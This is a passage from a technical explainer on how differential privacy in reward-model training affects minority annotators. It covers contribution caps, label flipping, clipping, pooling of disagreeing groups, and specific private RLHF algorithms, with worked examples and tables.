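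The last two columns of the table show each group's number of labels divided by the average size of the noise in a private count, which equals the cap when ε = 1. A higher ratio means the group would stand out more clearly from the noise if all its members agreed.

| Minority | Cap | Labels kept | Minority's share | Minority's labels relative to noise | Others' labels relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
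| 20 prolific annotators | 500 | 110,000 | 9.1% | 20 | 200 |
| | 50 | 101,000 | 1.0% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 200 occasional annotators | 100 | 182,000 | 1.1% | 20 | 1,800 |
| | 10 | 20,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |

The 20 prolific annotators stand out from the noise equally well at both caps, because counting more labels from each of them requires proportionally more noise to hide those labels. The lower cap does reduce their weight relative to the other annotators. The 200 occasional annotators gain relative weight and also stand out better from the noise, which no longer has to hide 100 labels from one person.

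This change in weight can decide which answer ranks first when the other annotators are divided. Suppose every label concerns the same kind of choice, the other annotators prefer answer A by 52% to 48%, and the whole minority prefers B. If the minority is the 20 prolific annotators, B wins by 58,000 labels to 52,000 at a cap of 500 but loses by 49,000 to 52,000 at a cap of 50. If the minority is the 200 occasional annotators, B loses by 88,400 to 93,600 at a cap of 100 but wins by 10,640 to 9,360 at a cap of 10.

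Whether the lower cap is fairer depends on whom the annotators are supposed to represent. If 9% of the chatbot's users hold the prolific minority's view, the minority's extra labels were making up for poor recruitment, and the cap undoes that correction. If only 1% of users hold the view, the cap removes excess influence.

Lowering the cap doesn't always move a group steadily towards its share of the annotators. Suppose 100 minority annotators supply 30 labels each, 450 others supply 10 each and another 450 supply 100 each. The minority has 5.7% of the labels without a cap, 14.3% with a cap of 30 and 10% with a cap of 10. The cap of 30 gives it more than its 10% share of the annotators because it removes labels only from the most prolific annotators, while the least active still supply only 10 each.

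### How low should the cap be?

A low cap biases the result, and a high cap requires more noise. Amin and colleagues first show this for a simple sum, such as the total number of labels. If person i contributes $x_i$ and the cap is T, then

$$\text{expected error}\;\le\;\frac{T}{\varepsilon}+\sum_i\max(0,\,x_i-T).$$

The first term is the noise and the second is the number of labels the cap removes, as in Xu and colleagues' bound for clipped gradients. Raising the cap by one label adds 1/ε to the noise and restores one label for each person above the cap, so it lowers the bound as long as more than 1/ε people are above the cap. The best cap by this bound is the k-th largest contribution, where k is 1/ε rounded up. At ε = 0.1 this is the tenth largest, so the cap removes labels from at most nine people. At ε = 1 or above it is the largest, so the cap removes no labels.

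This rule removes data only from the most prolific annotators, whatever their views. For the minority of 20 prolific annotators, the best cap is 500 as long as ε is at least 0.05. Below that, it drops to 50 and the minority loses nine tenths of its labels. For the minority of 200 occasional annotators, the cap of 10 that would help them is best under this rule only when ε is below about 0.0006. The rule measures error against the collected data, so raising the minority's share from 1.1% to 10% counts as an error.

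The rule also shows why a fixed choice of cap, such as the median contribution, can work badly. Amin and colleagues used differential privacy to estimate the size of a collection of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. A cap at the median or at the 95th percentile worked well for at most one value of ε. At other values, it either cut too many ratings or required too much noise.

A similar bound holds for training a model. If a cap of τ reduces n labels to $n_\tau$, the bias is at most $2\sqrt{1-n_\tau/n}$ on a loss scale from 0 to 1, as long as at least a quarter of the labels remain. The privacy noise term grows with $(\tau/(\varepsilon n_\tau))^2$, and ordinary sampling error grows as labels are lost. The bias matters when prolific annotators differ from the rest, but it disappears if everyone's data follow the same pattern, however many labels the cap removes.

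The share of labels kept can therefore be a poor measure of the harm to the minority. In the first example, the cap of 50 keeps 92% of the labels, but all 9,000 labels it removes come from the minority.

The problem persists as the dataset grows if some people always supply a fixed fraction of it. A cap that grows with the dataset keeps the noise large relative to the data, while a fixed cap reduces the contributions of more and more people until everyone counts about equally. In simulations at ε = 1 with very uneven participation, the best cap reduced the contributions of only two to eight people but still left a substantial error.

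The number of labels each annotator supplied is private too, so the developer has to choose the cap privately or rely on prior knowledge. Researchers have proposed several methods:

- *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring online advertising, sets each day's cap at a privately estimated quantile of the number of contributions per person.
- *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method for counts in a bounded set of categories that comes within a factor of two of the best cap.
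- For averages, *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) compares limits on the number of contributions, on their values and on both, and identifies the choice with the smallest worst-case error.

All of these aim for low overall error, so a cap can meet their standards while removing most of one group's weight. According to *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024), a strict cap cuts off the tail of the data, which may be the "most anomalous or interesting" part. The cap also creates a privacy risk, because the company has to keep a record of who supplied each label, which it could otherwise delete.

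### What happens when researchers fine-tune with a cap?

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails. The table gives the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Emails kept per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.67 | 30.13 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 34.26 | 28.74 | 19.88 |
| 10 | 35.23 | 28.51 | 19.53 |

At ε = 1, a cap of five worked best, because the extra noise at ten outweighed the benefit of more emails. At ε = 8, a cap of ten worked best. These caps are far stricter than the rule for a simple sum would give, probably because training adds noise to many parameters over many steps. A cap of five discards at least 73% of the Enron emails, since the average sender wrote 13.2 of them.

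After tuning, the gradient cap gave a slightly lower perplexity than the label cap (33.36 against 33.50 at ε = 1, and 28.32 against 28.51 at ε = 8). The differences were also small on summaries of books, where each book counted as one "person", and the label cap did slightly better at ε = 8.

We can learn little about weight from this comparison. When a sender had fewer than k emails, the researchers repeated some of them to reach k, so every sender also counted equally under the label cap. They acknowledge that the repetition may have hurt the label cap's results.

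They also tested which emails to keep. At ε = 8 and a cap of ten, keeping each sender's most surprising emails gave a perplexity of 28.40, and keeping the least surprising gave 28.58. The difference seems small, but the choice could matter a great deal for annotators. A developer who kept only each annotator's least surprising labels would tend to discard rare preferences, and an average over all annotators would hardly show the loss.

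### Dividing the budget among an annotator's labels

With randomised response, the developer can protect a whole annotator without discarding any labels. If an annotator supplies m labels, each gets a budget of ε/m, as in the earlier example of Maria's 50 labels. The developer must still cap m in advance, and each extra label allowed makes all the others noisier.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analysed this method for a linear reward model with d parameters and n annotators who supply m labels each. Apart from constants and a factor for how varied the compared answers are, their upper bound on the estimation error is

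$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/m}+1}{e^{\varepsilon/m}-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}.$$

For large m, the first factor is about 2m/ε, which outweighs the benefit of more labels. When they allow for directions in which the compared answers differ little, their error bound is of order $\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{d^2m/n}$. Collecting four times as many labels from the same people therefore doubles the bound. The table shows the effect at ε = 1.

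| Labels per annotator | Chance of keeping a label | Error bound relative to one label each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 50.5% | 6.5 |
| 500 | 50.05% | 20.7 |

By this bound, a company at ε = 1 would do best to use only one label from each annotator. At ε = 8, it would do best to use about four from each.

If each annotator divides the privacy budget by her own number of labels, prolific annotators fare even worse than under a cap. When a preference affects all of an annotator's labels, 500 labels together carry only about a tenth as much information about it as 50 would. Each of the 20 prolific annotators would then count for less than everyone else, and each of the 200 occasional annotators would count for more.

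The definition of differential privacy doesn't force the error to grow with m. Zhang, Lei and colleagues prove that any annotator-level method must have an error of at least order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt m\,n\,\varepsilon},$$

which falls as m grows. Their own algorithm, which removes annotators whose gradients lie far from the others', has an upper bound that also falls with m. But their analysis assumes that all annotators share one true reward model, so extra labels from one person reveal something about everybody's preferences. A hundred more labels from a majority annotator may teach the model very little about a minority.

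A company that can pay for only a fixed number of labels should spread them over more annotators. In an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts at ε = 1, a gradient cap required noise of 1.10 when each annotator supplied five labels and 2.40 when each supplied 50. When a batch has fewer annotators, each one makes up a larger share of the total and is harder to hide.

### How evenly do annotators share the work in real datasets?

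In two large public datasets, typical annotators do similar amounts of work. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to hold six conversations each with chatbots and rate the answers. Some people had technical problems or lost count, so the researchers also released a balanced subset with 1,246 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose between chatbot answers. It also compares both datasets with Anthropic's older collection of judgements about helpful and harmless answers.

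| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Mean per annotator | Median per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 67 |
| Anthropic | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | Unknown |

In PRISM and Community Alignment, the mean contribution per annotator is close to the median. A few very prolific annotators would have pulled the mean well above the median, as in the Enron data, where the mean is 13.2 emails and the median is 2. The two datasets therefore don't closely resemble either worked example, and a cap near the median would probably change most groups' weight only a little. But one group could still label less than another even when the overall mean and median are close, so a developer should compare contributions by group before setting a cap.

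The Anthropic data are much more concentrated. Most of the labels came from 28 people, who must have supplied more than 3,000 each on average, while the other 87 supplied fewer than 1,000 each. A strict cap would reduce the weight of a minority among the 28, as it did for the 20 prolific annotators, and increase the weight of one among the 87, as it did for the 200 occasional ones. A cap of 100 labels per person would also waste most of the data, leaving at most 11,500 labels, or 7% of the total. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which groups would gain, because the published data don't show who supplied which label.

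A cap also can't make up for people whom the company never recruited. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 PRISM participants and used each sample's average ratings to choose one chatbot for everyone. When they drew only white participants, the chosen chatbot tended to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative sample, but it left non-white participants worse off.

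## How much does pooling annotators already remove before privacy is added?

Pooling can remove all of a minority's influence when the minority and the majority disagree about the same answers, and adding privacy then changes little. But pooling may do no harm to a preference that concerns only prompts the minority sees, and privacy noise can then be the main reason a reward model fails to learn it.

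### One disagreement, with and without privacy

Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers, A and B. One annotator in ten belongs to a minority whose members choose A with probability 0.9. Everyone else chooses A with probability 0.2. The share of labels for A is then

$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2=0.27 .$$

A reward model fitted to all the labels gives B a lead of ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99 points. A model fitted only to the minority's labels would give A a lead of 2.20 points. Collecting more labels in the same mix doesn't help, because 27% of them would still favor A. The minority would have to supply 43% of the labels for A to come out ahead.

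Adding randomised response at ε = 1, which keeps each label with probability 0.73, raises the expected share of As to 0.39, because the flips push it towards an even split. If the company fits the reward model to these labels without correcting for the flips, B's lead shrinks to 0.43 points, but B still ranks first.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss function that corrects for the flips. For a single pair, it makes the same correction used earlier for the count of 300 annotators, and it restores the 0.27. But chance error is larger with privacy. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 without privacy. B still wins practically every time, since 27% is 23 points below an even split.

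Clipping distorts the same pair in the other direction, as in the earlier example of the ten dissenting annotators. With the same clipping bound of 0.3, the model predicts that 11% of annotators prefer A, and B's lead grows to 2.08 points.

In all these cases the model ranks B higher, which matches 80% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's. Adding privacy therefore doesn't reduce accuracy for the minority on this pair. But a separate model for the minority would have predicted 90% of its choices, so pooling lowered accuracy for the minority by 80 percentage points. A developer who compared only the private and non-private models would miss this loss.

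### A preference that concerns only the minority's prompts

Suppose instead that the minority supplies 100 labels on prompts that nobody else sees, such as questions about a religious fast, and chooses A-type answers 90% of the time. The other annotators supply 10,000 labels on other prompts, where their preferences are equally one-sided, so none of their labels contradict the minority's. If the model can score the minority's prompts separately, it gives A-type answers the same 2.20-point lead as a model trained on the minority alone. Even with only 100 labels, the standard error of the 90% rate is three percentage points.

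Randomised response at ε = 1 per label raises the standard error to ten percentage points, and the model still almost always ranks A first. At ε = 0.1 per label, the expected share of labels for A after random flipping is only 52%, and B gets the majority about a third of the time. An annotator-level guarantee of ε = 1 has this same effect if ten annotators supply ten labels each and divide their privacy budgets equally, because each label then gets ε = 0.1. With the 10,000 labels, the same noise per label almost never changes the result.

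At ε = 0.1, the minority's expected accuracy on these prompts falls from 90% to 62%, while the others' stays at 90%. Privacy causes all of this loss, but the size of the loss depends on the algorithm. A company that held the true labels and added noise once, to the count, would pick the wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

Pooling can still do harm here. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, a real reward model scores all prompts with the same parameters, which ties the scores together. Suppose the model's only feature is length. The minority prefers the shorter answer on its own prompts 90% of the time, and the other annotators prefer the longer answer on theirs equally often. If the differences in length are similar, the model learns from all 10,100 labels that 89% of choices go to the longer answer. It then ranks longer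 answers higher on the minority's prompts too, although the majority never saw those prompts.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. This can happen because the model must use the same weights to fit many other comparisons, which can matter more for the overall fit.

### Telling the four causes apart

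A company can separate the possible causes of a minority's loss by checking whether the loss remains without privacy and whether it shrinks with more labels in the same proportions, at the same clipping bound and ε.

| Cause | Example | Remains without privacy? | Shrinks with more labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | The model predicts 27% for A, but the minority's own rate is 90% | Yes | No |
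| Scarce data | 100 labels leave a standard error of 3 points | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping | A bound of 0.3 turns 27% into 11% | No | No |
| Noise | At ε = 0.1, 100 labels favour the wrong answer a third of the time | No | Yes |

A developer can get a rough answer by training with and without privacy on half the labels, then doing the same on all of them. The one exception to the table is randomised response when nobody corrects for the flips, because the bias towards an even split then remains however many labels the company collects. The causes can also combine, as clipping and noise did for the handwritten 8s.

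In real data, it is rarely possible to tell whether a model fits a small group poorly because the group supplied little data or because its data were pooled with other groups'. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model directly on human comparisons from PRISM and Community Alignment, without privacy. They measured how much more probable the model made the preferred answer than the rejected one. This margin tended to be smaller for education groups that supplied fewer comparisons. They argue that frequent comparisons dominate the gradient. But the smaller groups may also have had different preferences, which would make pooling part of the cause. The test samples contained only 425 comparisons each, so the averages for the smallest groups are uncertain.

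### Why a single reward cannot fit groups that disagree

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the problem in the first example into an impossibility result. They first show that fitting one reward model to everyone's labels produces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. Let φ* be the parameters that fit this average and φ_u the parameters that fit group u alone. Then

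$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where η_u is the group's share of the labels and D is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector. Δ measures how distinctive the group is. With only two groups, it is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it is the group's distance from a chosen comparison group, minus the largest distance between that comparison group and any of the others.

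In the first example, Δ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the minority's share is 0.1. The pooled probability therefore differs from the minority's by 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.63, the distance from 0.27 to 0.9. A small change in the parameters can change a probability only slightly, so the pooled and minority parameters must differ too. If the two answers have a single feature with values ½ and −½, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the difference between the parameters. The actual difference is 3.2, so the bound is loose.

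A chatbot trained on the pooled reward then does worse by the group's own standard than one trained for the group. Chakraborty and colleagues give a lower bound on this shortfall proportional to Δ(1 − η_u). Their proof supports only a bound proportional to the square of this quantity, which is smaller, but some shortfall remains whenever the group's preferences differ from the average.

The result rests on several assumptions:

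- The reward is linear in features of limited length, and the company has unlimited data.
- A Bradley-Terry model fits each group and also the pooled choices. With three or more answers, the pooled choices usually break this assumption, because an average of several Bradley-Terry models is rarely one itself.
- Training finds the best chatbot for an objective that rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original chatbot.
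- The chatbot gives every answer at least some minimum probability.
- One group is more distinctive than all the others.

The central point depends on few of these, because a single predicted probability can't equal both 0.9 and 0.2. This limit also affects the majority, but the majority loses less because the average is closer to its own rate.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a single reward model on annotators simulated by GPT-4. One group wanted answers that an elementary school child could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could.

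| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss had already occurred when the majority outnumbered it two to one. Scarce data alone can't explain an accuracy of 42%, because random guessing would be right about half the time. The model was ranking answers as the majority would. Real groups seldom have such opposed preferences, so a real minority would probably lose less.

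The theorem doesn't rule out a single chatbot that serves both groups. In another experiment, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones, and neither group cared much about the other's criterion. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews. Max-min training, which optimises for the worst-served group, produced reviews that were both positive and short.

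Separate reward models may help even when no group is smaller than the others. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 annotators who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The pooled model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, and separate models predicted 67.9%. This is weak evidence about pooling. A pooled model with enough data should do at least as well as guessing overall, so the low score is probably due in part to the small dataset of 971 comparisons.

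### Does averaging have to favour the majority?

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied fitting a linear model to each person and averaging the parameters. They found that the minority prevails in less than its proportionate share of disputes, so a group that makes up 10% of annotators gets its way in fewer than 10% of disputes. This share shrinks further as the groups disagree more.

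If all parameter vectors have length 1 and the differences between answers are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of disputes that a 10% minority wins depends only on the angle between the two groups' vectors.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by averaging the parameters |
|---|---|
| 30° | 9.7% |
| 90° | 7.0% |
| 150° | 2.3% |
| 180° | 0% |

At 180°, the groups want exactly opposite things, and the average vector points the same way as the majority's. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The End Justifies the Mean* to prove that averaging has the worst possible guarantee, because a minority of nearly half can lose every dispute.

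Baharav and colleagues also found an alternative, the angular mean, that still uses one fixed set of weights. It minimises the average squared angle to people's vectors instead of the squared distance. With two groups, it lies a tenth of the way from the majority's vector to a 10% minority's, so the minority wins 10% of disputes whatever the angle between the two vectors. For more groups, they prove that each group agrees with at least its proportionate share of all rankings, under the same assumption about directions. But when two groups are exact opposites, the minority gets its share only because a feature that neither group cares about decides some of the disputes.

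In real data on moral dilemmas, kidney allocation and food donation, people's vectors were similar enough that averaging was proportional too. When the researchers kept only the two features that caused the most disagreement, averaging gave the worst-served person in the kidney data about 0.3 times their proportionate share, while the angular mean gave them 3.3 times. These results are for averages of individual models, whereas an ordinary reward model fits everyone's labels at once, so the size of the effect may differ.

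Ordinary pooling doesn't always follow the majority either. With unlimited comparisons and an unconstrained score for each answer, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied this result to human feedback. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The model ranks B first because it is a compromise that nobody ranks last, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

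Many developers remove this protection by keeping only the majority label for each pair before training. A then beats both other answers and ranks first. In the 27% example, taking the majority of three random annotators would reduce A's share to 18%, again before any privacy is added.

### When is it legitimate to outvote a minority?

A company that must rank one of two answers first can't satisfy everyone. Ranking A first in the original example would go against 73% of the labels, and it's hard to see why a tenth of the annotators should decide for the rest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that the lesson of the Borda result is that developers apply a voting rule, often without intending to, and not that the rule is bad.

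Majority rule has a further justification if a question has one correct answer. If annotators err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that supporters of this argument still have to show that these assumptions hold for AI alignment. The assumptions fit a factual question much better than a shared religious or political view.

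Some minority labels are mistakes. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped 20% of the labels used to train an image generator, and its average score on an automatic measure of quality fell from 0.16 to 0.00. They concluded that training should give minority labels less weight. But random flips are errors by design, so the experiment doesn't show that sincere minority tastes do the same damage. Their method would reduce the weight of sincere minority labels as well as mistaken ones. In their own example of a sincere disagreement, 18 of 25 people preferred one image and seven preferred the other. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect different values or one person's misreading.

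Anyone who defends outvoting must also assume that the annotators were the right people to ask. According to *Position* (2026), aligning a model to "aggregate preference" in practice means aligning it to whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. A chatbot can also often give different users different answers, so the majority's preference is a weaker reason to overrule the minority than it is for a law that must apply to everyone.

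Losing one vote is normal, but if the minority in the first example disagrees with the majority in the same way on 100 questions, it loses all 100. Some questions are also unsuitable for a vote. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that surveys and weighted voting can't justify curtailing a minority's fundamental rights. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) treats sufficient support and minority protection as separate requirements. It lets a minority block an option, with blocking power that depends on how many people approve of that option.

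Pooled labels may not even show that a minority exists. The 27% for A could come from a population in which a tenth of annotators nearly always choose A and the rest choose it much less often, or from one in which everyone chooses it 27% of the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish such cases, but two can be under mild conditions. If each annotator judged two similar pairs, 11.7% would choose the A-type answer both times in the divided population and 7.3% in the uniform one. To use this difference, the company has to know which labels came from the same person.

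A view is erased, not just outvoted, when it disappears from the system. A reward model that gives A a 27% chance of being preferred still records the disagreement, but training a chatbot on that reward can remove it. If the original chatbot gives A and B equally often, training that weights the reward lightly can leave A at 27% of answers, while weighting it ten times as heavily reduces A to about one answer in 20,000. On prompts that only the minority sees, privacy noise can erase a preference that nobody voted against, so the case for majority rule does not justify that loss.

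## What do private reward-learning methods do to annotators who disagree with the majority?

The effect depends on the method. Flipping labels at random weakens every annotator's influence by the same factor, so dissenters keep their relative weight. An algorithm that removes unusual annotators can reduce a consistent minority's weight to zero. Another method learns several sets of preferences but discards the smaller ones. Most of these conclusions come from working through the algorithms, because the papers on them do not report accuracy for separate groups of annotators.

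### Flipping labels

Chowdhury and colleagues train the reward model on randomly flipped labels with a loss that corrects for the flips. They proved that the expected gradient of a randomised label is the gradient of the true label multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This factor is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8. It is the same for every label, regardless of who supplied it or how badly the model predicted it.

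In the earlier example, 90 of 100 annotators prefer answer A. When the model predicts that 90% prefer A, each dissenting label has a gradient of length 0.9 and each majority label has one of length 0.1. At ε = 1, randomised response shrinks the expected lengths to 0.42 and 0.05. The expected gradient of a dissenting label is still nine times as long as that of a majority label, so on average the model still predicts 90%. Clipping at 0.3 reduced that ratio to three and moved the prediction to 97%.

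Flipping labels adds random error. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of this error is about 10 percentage points with 100 labels, as in the earlier example, but only 0.3 points with 100,000.

When a trusted party holds the true labels, Chowdhury and colleagues instead use objective perturbation, which adds one random term to the training loss, tilting it in a random direction. This also avoids clipping. For the same pair at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the tilt gives the prediction a standard deviation of about 4 points with 100 labels and 0.004 points with 100,000 (ignoring a penalty on large parameters that the method also adds). The harm therefore depends on the number of labels, not on whether an annotator agrees with the majority.

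Chowdhury and colleagues also analysed the standard approach, which fits the reward model to the probability of each randomised label. Their guarantee holds only if ε is larger than the largest difference in reward that the model allows. A model that can express a 95% preference must allow a difference of about three points, so the guarantee would require an ε above 3. This is a limit of the proof, and the standard approach may still work at smaller values of ε.

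All these guarantees measure error as the distance from a single true reward model that everyone is assumed to share. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same assumption in their simulations, where they draw between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons from one randomly chosen reward model. Their simulated annotators sometimes choose differently by chance, but no group has different values. A small estimation error in this setting means the method recovers a shared preference well. If the annotators belong to two groups with different values, the method will recover something close to the pooled preference, with the losses already described.

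### Adding noise at every stage or only once

According to Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2023) used DP-SGD at every stage of the usual training process in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*: fine-tuning the language model on example answers, training the reward model, and training the chatbot against that reward.

Cho and Sun argue that this wastes privacy budget. If the same comparisons train both the reward model and the chatbot, the developer has to split either the data or the budget between the two stages. Either split can make errors more likely for a small group. By the earlier formula for a noisy count, at ε = 0.1, a single count would get the preference of a unanimous group of 60 wrong 2.5% of the time. With half the group or half the budget, the error rate would rise to 11%.

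Cho and Sun also argue that clipping does more damage when applied to the chatbot than to the reward model. The chatbot's gradient depends on the logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer. They say this gradient has no upper limit, because computing it involves dividing by the probability, which can be close to zero. This somewhat overstates the problem for language models, because the gradient for each word is bounded with respect to the scores that enter the output layer. But that gradient is still larger for improbable words. Its length is close to 0 for a word the chatbot was almost certain to write and at least 1 for a word it almost never writes. Clipping therefore probably shortens the gradients most for answers the chatbot rarely gives, which may include the ones a minority prefers.

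Cho and Sun instead apply differential privacy only to the reward model, since training the chatbot against it uses no further privacy budget. They recommend the remedy for clipping described earlier, a linear reward model with features of limited length. In their simulations, clipping had essentially no effect.

The table shows results for 1,000 simulated comparisons at ε = 1, with a strong penalty for departing from the original chatbot. A score of 0 means the best possible chatbot, and 1 means no improvement on the original. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

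| Where differential privacy applies | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward model only | 0.43 |
| Reward model and chatbot, with half the data each | 1.06 |
| Chatbot only, with direct preference optimisation | 4.80 |

Private training therefore made the chatbot worse than no training at all. The reward-only method had a smaller advantage when penalties were weaker. With the weakest penalty, direct preference optimisation did better at 100 comparisons, but the reward-only method had overtaken it by 1,000.

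Cho and Sun also trained a private reward model on 32,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. It predicted 58.9% of held-out choices at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Their privately trained chatbots scored 52–53%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because a chatbot's prediction counted as correct if it gave the chosen answer a higher total probability than the rejected one, and longer answers tend to have lower total probability. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed with ε, so the simple linear layer, rather than the noise, was probably its main limit.

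An average accuracy of 59.7% could hide a serious failure for a minority. The average would be the same if the model predicted 40% of choices correctly for a tenth of the annotators and 61.9% for everyone else.

The reward-only method has another weakness when the chatbot writes long answers, because the reward model can't select an answer that the chatbot never wrote. Cho and Sun have the original chatbot write several candidates and use the reward model to choose among them. In one of their examples, a user asks for an executive's phone number. With two or four candidates, the system returned an invented number, and with eight or more it refused, as the annotators had preferred. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are the kind a minority wants, at least one such answer appears among eight candidates 34% of the time, and among 32 candidates 81% of the time.

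Cho and Sun prove a lower limit on the error by imagining two populations that differ only in which answer is better for one rare kind of prompt. Only the few comparisons on that kind of prompt can distinguish the populations, and differential privacy limits how strongly those comparisons can affect the model. But their measure of quality averages over all prompts. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the total, the model's error on it counts for only 1% of the average, even if the model fails on it completely.

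The paper's method assumes one linear reward describes everyone. The paper suggests learning several reward models when groups differ, but leaves open how to combine them privately.

### Removing annotators who stand out

Zhang and colleagues designed AUP-RLHF to protect everything an annotator contributes. It avoids the growing error that comes from dividing a privacy budget among an annotator's labels. It also needs no clipping, because it removes annotators whose gradients are far from the others'. Each training step works as follows:

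1. Draw a random batch of annotators and average the gradients of each annotator's labels.
2. Count the pairs of annotators whose average gradients lie within a distance τ of each other, and add noise to the result. If fewer than 80% of pairs are this close, stop training.
3. For each annotator, count how many members of the batch lie within 2τ. Remove annotators who are close to fewer than half of the batch, and keep those who are close to at least two thirds. Keep the others with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 between these limits.
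4. Average the remaining gradients, add noise in proportion to τ, and update the reward model.

The noise can be small because it only has to hide the influence of an annotator who resembles most of the others. If all annotators share one preference, their average gradients differ only by chance, and the differences shrink with the square root of the number of labels each annotator supplies. Zhang and colleagues call the annotators who remain a "high-quality, concentrated subset", which is reasonable under their assumption of one shared preference.

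If annotators have different preferences, the same rules can exclude a minority. This is a deduction from the algorithm, and not something Zhang and colleagues observed. Suppose a share p of the batch belongs to a minority. Annotators within each group are less than τ apart, and the groups are more than 2τ apart. The share of pairs that are close is then

$$(1-p)^2+p^2 .$$

In a batch of 100 annotators with ten in the minority, 82% of pairs are close, so training continues. Each minority annotator is close to only ten people, far fewer than half the batch, so the algorithm removes all ten. With 15 in the minority, only 74.5% of pairs are close, and training stops for everyone. This happens whenever a distinct minority exceeds 11.3% of the batch, because the share of close pairs then falls below 80%. The algorithm removes a distinct minority smaller than that.

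The result also depends on how far apart the groups are.

| Distance between the groups | Minority below 11.3% | Minority above 11.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to τ | Kept | Kept |
| Between τ and 2τ | Kept | Training stops |
| More than 2τ | Removed | Training stops |

Several small minorities can together stop training even if none could do so alone. With 89% in the majority and 11% in one minority, 80.4% of pairs are close. If that 11% is instead split into 11 unrelated groups of 1% each, 79.3% are close.

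Random variation between batches lowers the practical limit further. If 8% of annotators belong to the minority and each batch contains 100 people, about one batch in ten will include at least 12 minority annotators, which is enough to fail the test before the algorithm adds noise. The chance of passing 50 steps in a row would be less than 1%. Larger batches would vary less. A developer whose training keeps stopping could raise τ, which would retain more of the minority but add more noise.

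Whether any of this happens in practice depends on τ. Zhang and colleagues' theorem sets it at

$$\tau=\frac{4L\,\log(n\,d\,m\,e^{\varepsilon}\,T/\delta)}{\sqrt m},$$

where L is the maximum length of an answer's feature vector, n the number of annotators, d the number of parameters, m the number of labels per annotator and T the number of steps. With 50 labels from each of 1,800 annotators at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, τ is at least 17L. But two average gradients can never be more than 4L apart, so everyone would count as close and the algorithm would remove nobody. It would also add a great deal of noise.

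The experiments probably used a much smaller τ, because AUP-RLHF usually added less noise than a gradient cap. The table shows the noise for summarising Reddit posts.

| ε | Labels per annotator | AUP-RLHF | Gradient cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 50 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

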